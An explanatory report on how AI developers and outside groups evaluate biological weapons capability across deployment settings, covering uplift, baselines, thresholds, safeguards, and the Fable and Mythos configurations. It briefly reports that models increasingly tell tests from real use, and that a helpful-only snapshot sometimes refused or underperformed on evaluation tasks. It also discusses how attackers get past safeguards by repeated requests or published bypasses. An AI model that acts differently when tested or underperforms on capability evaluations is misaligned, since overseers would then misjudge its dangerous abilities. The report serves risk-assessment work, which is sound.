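# Evaluating dangerous biological capabilities in AI systems across deployment settings

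## What are biological capability evaluations, and what is a deployment setting?

A biological capability evaluation tests how much an AI system could help someone develop a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. Most of the systems they test are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others are biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genes or genomes.

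The results bear on who should be able to use a model and under what conditions. A model's deployment setting is the set of conditions under which it is used, including who has access, which safeguards are on, which tools the model can use, and what the provider can see or revoke. One model can have several settings at once. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no extra training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. A configuration is a set of weights together with its safeguards, tools, computing budget and access rules, so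 GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra are two configurations of the same weights. Every evaluation tests a particular configuration, even if the tester doesn't record which one.

### How AI might contribute to a biological attack

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides a biological attack into five stages: ideation, design, acquisition of materials and equipment, building (production and formulation) and release. It adds a sixth, "amplify", for uses of AI that would increase an attack's effect on society without altering its physical effect. An attempt can fail at any stage, and a model that makes one stage easier may not help with the next, so a good answer to a planning question is fairly weak evidence about whether a model would help an attack succeed. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point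 out in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that an attacker with a competent plan would still need sophisticated equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise counts physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

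AI could lower some of these barriers in two ways. It could widen access to known threats by helping people without the necessary skill recreate something that specialists already understand. Much of the information for this already exists somewhere, and the model would explain it, adapt it to the user's situation and work out why an attempt went wrong. AI could also help a capable team develop a novel threat. No one has written down how to do this, and the scientific judgement it requires is scarce. Help with known threats matters because many more people could then attempt an attack. Few people could plausibly attack with a novel threat, but existing vaccines, treatments and detection methods may not work against it.

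Evaluators disagree about which capabilities to test first. Pannu and colleagues would ask whether a model substantially simplifies, speeds up or enables work capable of causing a pandemic in people, animals or plants, since there may be little chance of stopping one after it begins. They prefer this to asking "does this model help with bioweapons planning?", which they consider ambiguous and hard to apply to anything except a language model. They also think the user's intent doesn't matter, because a laboratory accident could do the same damage. This focus can miss smaller attacks that company policies also cover. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, well short of a pandemic.

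The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before deployment could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This result reflects the limits of the tests and does not mean that anyone saw a novice succeed.

### Threat actors, uplift and baselines

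Whether a model's help matters depends on who receives it. A threat actor is a type of person or group that might misuse a system, and evaluators describe one by skill, resources and intent. Threat actors range from individuals with no scientific training, through people with a general technical education (such as an undergraduate science degree) and people with a doctorate in a relevant field, to state programmes with expert teams and their own laboratories. All except the state programmes may work alone or in a small cell, with or without money.

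Companies label these people differently. OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes a complete layperson. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the Frontier Model Forum, includes a table of company policies from May 2025 in which Microsoft called roughly the same person, someone with a science or engineering education, "medium-skilled" and used "low-skilled" for people below that level. Two companies can therefore both report a finding about unskilled users and mean different users. Definitions also need to specify the attacker's resources. In the version of Anthropic's policy quoted in the same table, the attacker had funding and up to a year of time.

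Uplift is the improvement in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with a stated alternative, called the baseline. In a hypothetical study, 10% of participants complete a laboratory task with internet search, and 25% complete it with search and a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group could also use last year's models, and 20% of that group succeeded, the new model's uplift would be only 5 points. Both figures are correct, so a report of uplift is nearly meaningless unless it states the baseline.

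Evaluators commonly compare a new model either with whatever is available today or with what was available in a fixed past year. A current baseline rises every year, so a series of small increments can hide a large total increase in what people can do. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem. A fixed baseline avoids it but becomes less realistic over time, because a real attacker who couldn't use the new model could turn to other current ones. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A fixed baseline seems better for assessing whether society faces a new danger, and a current one for assessing what one additional release would add to that danger.

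### The main kinds of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological evaluations by method and domain. The methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. The domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes, where the system carries out steps of the work itself. Tests of safeguards span multiple methods and domains.

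**Question benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions that a tester puts to a model and scores, usually automatically. They cost little to run, can be repeated, and allow comparison between models. They measure what the model can state or work out, not whether a person could act on it. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Infobae reports results from a biological-risk knowledge test that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%, counting each model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. The two models have identical weights, so the gap probably comes from refusals rather than a difference in knowledge. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra 29.2%. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training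 may hide. For GPT-Rosalind-6 this score was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicative of high capability. Testers can also avoid the problem by using a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or other safeguards. For this reason, developers run many of their capability tests before they add such protections.

**Agentic tasks** give the system a goal and some software tools and let it work through many steps. A language model used this way is an AI agent. The score depends on whether the agent finishes the job, so these tasks come closer to testing execution than questions do. But the score also depends heavily on the tools and computing time the tester provides. In one benign example, a test of genomic data analysis, success at the first attempt rose from 16.7% with the previous GPT-Rosalind to 37.7% with GPT-Rosalind-6, but OpenAI ran the test in a different set-up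 from the one its customers use.

In **expert red-teaming**, specialists talk with the system and try to get harmful help from it. They can follow up on a vague answer, change approach and notice dangers that no one thought to write a question about. When safeguards are on, red-teaming measures how well they hold against an opponent who adapts. But the results depend on who the experts were and how long they had, and another team may not reproduce them.

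**Controlled human studies** measure uplift directly. Researchers assign participants, usually at random, to work with either the AI system or the baseline resources, then compare how well the groups do. The task can be on paper, on a computer or in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. These studies come closest to answering the question policymakers care about, but they need recruits, supervision and safe stand-in tasks, and the participants are only playing the role of an attacker.

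**Safeguard tests** measure how an AI system responds when its protections are on. These protections may include refusals trained into the model and safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check requests or answers and can block or reroute them. A safeguard can fail by allowing an answer to a dangerous request or by turning away a legitimate one, so a useful test measures both. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, does this with a set of benign, dual-use (relevant to both medicine and harm) and high-risk prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models on the test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Because these rates come from a standard list of prompts, they don't show how the system would fare against a persistent adversary.

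Benchmarks, one of the cheaper methods, are the most common form of biological evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum lists eighteen public documents from 2023 and 2024 that describe or refer to biological evaluations. Twelve involved benchmarks, six involved red-teaming, and six involved controlled studies, with some overlap. No single method is enough to determine whether a model is above or below a capability threshold, and the Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so any of these methods could miss a dangerous ability before deployment.

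### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, or on an estimate of the likelihood and size of the harm. Computing power is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly, and estimates of harm are very uncertain. Most companies have settled on ability as a compromise for biology.

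OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in version 2 of 15 April 2025, has two levels for biological and chemical capability:

- **High:** the model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means relative to what they could have done anyway, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
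- **Critical:** the model can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", for instance one comparable to a novel agent in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for the gravest biological agents. A model also reaches Critical if people can connect it to tools and equipment so that it takes a regulated or novel biological threat through the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle "without human intervention".

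Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets its thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. They go by the names CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological":

- **CB-1 (non-novel weapons):** the system can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate technical degree, to create or obtain, and to deploy, chemical and/or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".
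- **CB-2 (novel weapons):** the system can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm, on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In practice, a well-resourced team could use the model to accomplish design and deployment from end to end, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

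Anthropic's footnotes partly explain the CB-2 terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds, and "otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May, saying that the new version better tracks the threat it has in mind. The earlier text centred on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But the new threshold looks narrower, because a model could speed up a moderately resourced team considerably without being able to replace the specialist.

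OpenAI's High resembles Anthropic's CB-1, and Critical resembles CB-2, but neither pair is interchangeable. High concerns the creation of a threat, whereas CB-1 also includes deployment and a potential for catastrophe. High also has a named baseline year, unlike CB-1. Critical can also apply to a model that completes the work by itself with laboratory equipment, which CB-2 does not cover. Neither policy quantifies "meaningful" or "significantly", so people at each company must judge how much help is enough.

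These definitions may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework, after its Astra model came near the Critical level in cybersecurity. At the end of October, OpenAI was still rating biological capability as High or Critical.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do and doesn't specify its deployment setting. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats a family of models built for worldwide release as High in biology. GPT-Rosalind-6, which only approved organisations can use, has the same rating.

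### The range of settings

Deployment settings differ most in how much control the provider keeps. The provider has almost no control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. The table lists the usual arrangements from least provider control to most, though individual contracts differ.

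| Setting | Who can enter | What the provider sees | Can the provider revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented | Perhaps the download; nothing of later private use | No: existing copies keep working |
| Public app | Almost anyone who opens an account | Requests, answers and account details | Yes, though a banned user may return under another name |
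| Programming interface and cloud platforms | Developers and businesses, and through their products often the public | Traffic on its own interface; on a cloud platform, what the arrangement allows; often not the final user's identity | Yes for the customer; harder for one user behind that customer |
| Enterprise contract | Staff of a customer organisation | The customer's identity; content as far as the contract permits | Yes, under the contract's terms |
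| Trusted access | Users or organisations that the provider has vetted | Identity and stated purpose; usually some record of use | Yes, for a user or a whole organisation |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Potentially everything, if it keeps and checks records | Yes, at once |

Settings with tighter control over access often have looser limits on what the model will say. Under a plan Anthropic described in October 2024, the general public would get the standard safeguards, while partners who passed a check of their trustworthiness and purpose could have them adjusted. The vetting would compensate for the looser safeguards. The refusal rates of GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra follow the same pattern. The rows are therefore ordered by control over access, not by risk. A vetted customer may get a model that answers more than the public's does, and the safety of that arrangement depends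 on the vetting.

One product can also fall into several rows. Infobae reports that approved customers can use GPT-Rosalind-6 in two of OpenAI's work products, need separate approval for the API, and cannot get it through Amazon's cloud platform. Theft can also change a model's deployment setting, because someone who steals the weights of a hosted model has, for practical purposes, an open-weight model. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers make a safety argument that covers both misuse of their products and theft of the weights.

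Internal use also counts as deployment, because staff may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and the provider can see what they do only as well as its monitoring allows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

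### Connected tools

The tools a model can use are a separate dimension, because they can vary within every row of the table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes language models as essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote its first policy in 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and take many steps unaided. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a system with a browser, a terminal for running code and links to outside data sources. OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence of meaningful help.

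Even a search tool can change a result. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark called World Class Bio, and OpenAI first published a score of 61.6%. Infobae reports that OpenAI later corrected this to 59.2% because Astra had web search on in the original run and the models in the comparison did not. The difference is small, and on another task it could be larger or absent. Biological design tools and automated laboratories, where robots run experiments from digital instructions, could matter far more because they supply abilities that a language model lacks. Pannu and colleagues found in 2024 that none of the few published studies had assessed language models combined with such tools.

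Who decides which tools a model has depends on the setting. If the weights are downloadable, the user decides. On a hosted service, the provider chooses the built-in tools, but customers with API access can often attach others, and anyone can copy an answer into a separate program. The provider has the most control when it uses the model internally. OpenAI, for example, now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A description of a setting such as "internal use" or "public app" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tools.

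## Can one test result serve for every setting?

One set of weights can end up in dozens of configurations, and no developer can run a full set of biological evaluations on each. It would be very convenient if a single test, under the worst conditions a developer can arrange, settled the matter for all of them. There is a decent argument that it can:

1. A model's abilities lie in its weights. A classifier or an access rule can keep an ability away from some users, but the ability is still there.
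2. Safeguards can fail. Users may find ways around them, staff may misuse their access, and thieves may steal the weights.
3. Testers should therefore take a helpful-only model, give it good tools and skilled users, and measure how much it helps. No other configuration of the same weights should help an attacker more, so the result is an upper bound for every setting.

If the upper bound on how much the model could help an attacker is low, the developer can release the model in any setting, even as a download, without worrying much about biological weapons. If the bound is high, the developer should plan for an attacker who gets all of that help.

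A worst-case result also stays valid for longer than the result of a safeguard test. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public two months earlier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anyone who had tested the safeguards in June would have had to test them again, but tests of the model's underlying ability still held because the weights hadn't changed.

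It's hard to argue with the claims about weights and safeguards. The upper bound is the weak part of the argument.

### How far the upper bound reaches

A worst-case test shows what the model can do with the tools, computing budget and human help that the testers gave it. Someone with more of these resources may get more capability from the same weights.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report of test results released with the models on 9 June, describes a task in which the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score. The model must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Anthropic first allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. It then ran a second version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier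 model's attempts. With the extra resources, Mythos 5 did better on every measure except its predictions across the full set of sequences. A tester who had stopped after the first version would have set the upper bound on the model's ability too low.

Extra resources sometimes make a model perform worse, so testers can't find its best performance just by giving it everything they have. In one task, models predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell, of a type used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Several earlier Claude models did worse when Anthropic gave them public data on a related virus, which was easy to misread, than when they relied on reasoning alone. Mythos 5 did about as well with the data as without it. The most capable set-up may therefore include a given resource for one model and exclude it for another, and testers have to try several set-ups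 to find it.

Test results also depend on who is using the model. In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise in both the science and using language models, and often several rounds of attempts. Performance drops quickly without these. A worst-case test with expert users will therefore overstate what a novice could get. It could also understate what a state programme would get, since a state could spend months on the problem and testers usually have days.

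Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5, a copy saved before training ended, for red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known weapons. The company never directly compared this snapshot with the final model, though it expected the relevant abilities to be broadly similar. The snapshot also showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, which a helpful-only model is supposed to avoid.

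This problem looks more serious in Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026). Expert testers found that the helpful-only version made overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as estimates. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final Mythos 5.1, but suspects they are somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the model customers can use is a bit more capable than the one the experts tested, and the "upper bound" is too low. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

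A worst-case test is still probably the most useful single test a developer can run. But the developer needs to describe the set-up when reporting the result, and the test can't show who will get access to the model or whether the safeguards work.

### Four things an evaluation can test

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, and Concordia AI have brought together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to make biological evaluations easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* distinguishes evaluations by whether they test the model itself, one particular system built on it, the safeguards around it, or how much better people do with AI than without it. Each kind of evaluation supports a different conclusion.

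| What the evaluation tests | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | What the weights can do on certain tasks, given the testers' tools and effort | Who can use the model, and whether safeguards would stop them |
| Configured system | How well one combination of weights, instructions, tools, settings and safeguards performs | How a different combination would perform |
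| Safeguards | Whether the controls prevent or limit harmful help in that configuration | Whether the model has the ability that the controls are meant to block |
| Human performance with AI | How much access to the AI changed the results of these participants on these tasks | Whether other people, with other resources, would see the same change |

It is a mistake to use a test result from one setting to draw a conclusion about another. For example, a public chatbot's refusals don't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Nor can we conclude from a helpful-only model's high score that the public can get the same answers.

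NTI accepts a low capability score as evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the testers drew out the system's best performance. Otherwise the score may reflect how the model was tested. Even a minor setting, such as how much a model reasons before answering, can change the score, and evaluators don't always report it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has called for developers to report results separately for each configuration.

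None of the four kinds of evaluation measures biological risk directly. Before a result is used to support a claim about risk, NTI wants a threat model that names the attacker, the deployment environment and the route to harm. It also wants evidence that the ability tested would remove or weaken a bottleneck on that route, or make the harm worse. Helping an attacker work out why an experiment failed could therefore matter more than a better score on a knowledge test, if the attacker would otherwise have been stuck at that step.

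### A formula for comparing settings

Suppose a developer has one set of weights and wants to know how dangerous it would be in several settings. A rough estimate is:

**added successes = attempts by people with access × rise in success probability from the unsafeguarded model × share of attempts in which safeguards fail**

"Added successes" means the expected number of successful attacks that would not have happened without the model. In the following example, where all the numbers are invented, the unsafeguarded model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002.

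| Setting | Attempts | Rise in success probability | Share in which safeguards fail | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 0.002 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Public service | 100 | 0.002 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Vetted access, no blocking | 1 | 0.002 | 100% | 0.002 |

The open release is 20 times as dangerous as the public service, which is five times as dangerous as vetted access. Vetted access is the least dangerous, even though nothing blocks its users, because only one attacker gets in. That advantage disappears if five attackers pass the vetting and make one attempt each, which brings the total to 0.01, the same as for the public service. It would also disappear if the public safeguards failed in only 1% of attempts, because the public service's total would then equal that of a single attacker with vetted access.

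The rise in success probability is the same in every row. If a better capability test showed that it was ten times larger, all three totals would grow tenfold and their order would stay the same. So even a perfect worst-case test can't show the developer which setting is safest, but it can show how much the choice matters. If the rise is zero, every total is zero, so one result serves for every setting.

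Showing that the rise is close to zero is hard, though, because a small study can easily miss a small effect. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without the model and 1.2% of the time with it. A study would need more than 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No one is going to run a study that large, so researchers test individual steps, where success is more common, and then reason about what the results mean for a whole attack.

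The other two factors need different evidence. Safeguard tests help estimate the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. No test of an AI system can measure how many people will attempt an attack, so that number has to be estimated from intelligence work, the historical record and judgement. For vetted access, that number also depends on how good the vetting is.

Developers also can't take the failure rate from a standard safeguard test, because such tests usually count single requests and the formula counts whole attempts. If each request has a 5% chance of getting through and the tries are independent, someone who tries 20 times will get at least one answer about 64% of the time. But an attacker may need many dangerous answers, and the provider may ban the attacker before they have enough. The failure rate for whole attempts could therefore be well above or below 5%.

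The formula also leaves out severity, among other things. It counts an attack that kills ten people and one that starts a pandemic as one success each, so the setting with the fewest added successes isn't necessarily the one with the least expected harm.

Failures can also be correlated. If someone publishes a reliable way past a provider's safeguards, the failure share could rise from 5% to nearly 100% for everyone at once. Until the provider fixed this, the public service in the example would be about as dangerous as the open release. A long-run average of 5% could describe a service that fails a little all the time or one that fails completely for a few weeks, which need different precautions.

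Finally, attackers differ. A vetted user is likely to be a trained scientist with a laboratory, and the model might raise that person's chance of success by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a typical member of the public. One such attacker would mean 0.02 added successes, twice the total for the whole public service. A developer could calculate added successes separately for each type of attacker and weight the results by severity. This would be better in principle, but it would require even more numbers that nobody knows.

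### Fable and Mythos: one model in two configurations

Anthropic faced this question in June 2026, when it released the same weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. When its classifiers detected a request about biology or chemistry, they usually passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted.

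The name "Mythos 5" covers several configurations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the first partners, who defend important software, would get the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. A planned programme for biology researchers would instead remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. In the system card, Anthropic also uses "Mythos 5" for the model without any safeguards, as a measure of underlying ability. The earlier helpful-only snapshot is another version, with different weights. Readers of a biological result for "Mythos 5" therefore need to check which version the testers used.

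The table shows which version Anthropic tested for each kind of evidence and what it concluded about CB-1 (substantial help with known weapons) and CB-2 (replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons).

| | Version 5, June 2026 | Version 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on known weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
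| Expert red-teaming | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Generally an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests relevant to novel weapons | Final Mythos 5 | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| CB-1 | Treated as reached | Treated as reached |
| CB-2 | Not reached, but near the border | Not reached, with some uncertainty |

The September card is inconsistent about which version of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic tested. In one passage Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, and in another it says several scores came from the earlier helpful-only version. The second account is probably right, since Anthropic explains there that refusals would have lowered the scores on those tasks.

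These tests are evidence about the underlying model, so the CB-1 and CB-2 judgements apply equally to Fable and Mythos. None of the tests measures the safeguards that the public encounters when using Fable.

Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement for Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise with a defensive purpose. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all the specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise.

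Six teams is a very small sample, and every team had Mythos. The exercise therefore compares non-specialists with specialists when both have the model, and doesn't directly show how either group would have done without it. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but no one tested that estimate.

Anthropic decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5 mainly because the model rarely came up with new approaches and had poor strategic judgement, such as carrying out a plan even after detecting flaws in it. But the company thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances. It wrote in the card's summary that the unsafeguarded model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

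This is consistent with the CB-2 judgement, since a model can help a good team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model below CB-2 may still be unsafe for experts to use without safeguards, and Anthropic didn't assume otherwise. It gave Fable 5 broader biology safeguards than its earlier models had, and planned to let vetted biologists apply for access without those safeguards.

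In the formula, the broader safeguards were meant to reduce the share of attempts that get through on the public service, and the vetting was meant to reduce the number of attempts by people with fuller access. Both are less effective against a state. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state actor making a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting at the unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not think states were prioritizing this. It judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

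The evidence on Mythos 5.1 seemed more reassuring. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five biologists, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. Biology experts who had red-teamed both versions rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5, and some rated it lower, but the automated tests showed modest gains.

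Red-teaming found two weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic added to its reasons for ruling out CB-2. The model sometimes misrepresented the findings of published research, and it made laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff. But the red-teamers generally used the helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspects such weaknesses are more pronounced. A low rating from that version is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for the reason NTI gives about low scores in general. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also notes that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Most of those evaluations used the helpful-only version.

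Anthropic's conclusion could still be correct. The company saw similar faults in the final model, and better prompting didn't close the gaps in ideas and knowledge. It also didn't rely on the threshold alone, since it kept broader biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 than on weaker models such as Claude Opus 5.

In November 2026 Anthropic released version 5.2, again as one model in two configurations, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, mostly reports scores for Fable with its safeguards on, and gives Mythos scores where those safeguards would interfere. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score by less than a point. For protein design, the page gives only a Mythos score, 85.1%. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* likewise reports the company's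 claim that Mythos accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells.

Comparing versions is harder than comparing the two configurations of 5.2. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same research test, 22 points below Fable 5.2. Some of that gain may have come from the safeguards rather than the weights, because Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that the new Fable has about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks. A score for Mythos 5.1 on this test would separate the two effects, but the page doesn't include one. It does include protein design scores for both Mythos versions, which rose from 79.1% to 85.1%. That increase is better evidence of a more capable underlying model.

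The product page contains no CB-1 or CB-2 judgement for 5.2. Anthropic refers readers to the model's system card for safety results. The September judgement on Mythos 5.1 can't substitute for one on 5.2, because it concerned different weights that did worse at protein design.

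## How much does a model add to what the internet already offers?

In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed advice on obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. The experts' transcripts aren't enough to test this claim, because they don't show what the same people could have found with a search engine in the same time.

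The companies' reply is a version of the early sceptics' argument, described in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that a language model couldn't give an attacker anything that a search engine wouldn't. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, answers that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is starkly different from hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing. He may well be right, but his claim is about what people manage to do, so testing it requires a controlled study. The result helps estimate the rise in success probability in the formula above, at least for the steps that the study covers.

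### The internet as a baseline

By 2025 search engines often put an AI-written summary above their results, so an "internet only" comparison group with ordinary search would have been using AI too. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked chatbots and these summaries for their comparison group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had theirs use a search tab that leaves the summaries out. Both teams therefore compared AI with a version of the internet that many people no longer see.

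That is a sensible way to measure the effect of AI as a whole, and it is fairly close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition of High. To show what one more release would add, the comparison group should also have the best alternative models in the form an attacker could use, since a model that would refuse to help is a poor alternative.

A trial with three groups could measure both effects and avoid the "shifting goalpost" problem. One group would have search alone, the second would have search and existing models, and the third would have those plus the new model. This would take about 50% more participants than a two-group trial, and probably more, because the gap between last year's models and this year's is likely to be smaller than the gap between AI and no AI. None of the trials described below did this, and all of them used the internet without AI as the baseline.

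### The internet as a tool

Letting a model browse the internet can change the results in either kind of test. When a model answers questions alone, browsing gives it information that wasn't in its training data. When a person works with the model, browsing probably matters less, because the person can find a page and paste it in. But a novice may not know which page to look for.

Existing studies provide little evidence about how much browsing contributes. In an early trial, OpenAI turned off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and acknowledged that these tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. Zhang and colleagues gave participants Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, with a limit of one request an hour. They didn't test a group that had the models without this tool, so its contribution is unknown.

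For one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the key method. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant, although AI helped on all seven other test sets. The researchers suspect that providing the paper meant participants only had to read the literature, not search for it. If so, much of a model's usual value on such a problem lies in finding the right source. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for participants, and the models sometimes refused to help.

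Browsing also makes scores on public tests harder to trust. A few participants in the same study found questions from two of the tests posted in full online. A browsing model could find them too, and its score would then partly measure how well it looks up answers. Testers can use unpublished questions and report scores with and without browsing. The score with browsing is more relevant for most settings, since an attacker would have the internet.

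### Planning on paper

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the largest of the early trials. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. In sessions of up to five hours, each person wrote answers to five research tasks, which covered the stages of an attack from ideation to release. The graders didn't know who had used the model.

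With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and by 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and a trial of this size could have detected only very large effects.

Refusals may explain some of the gap between the experts' and the students' gains from GPT-4, because OpenAI gave the experts a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students apparently had the ordinary model. The gain in completeness may also have arisen because models write long answers, while people using search don't always write down every detail they find. One result favours the sceptics: OpenAI looked at what participants had searched for and concluded that detailed technical information was easier to find online than it had expected.

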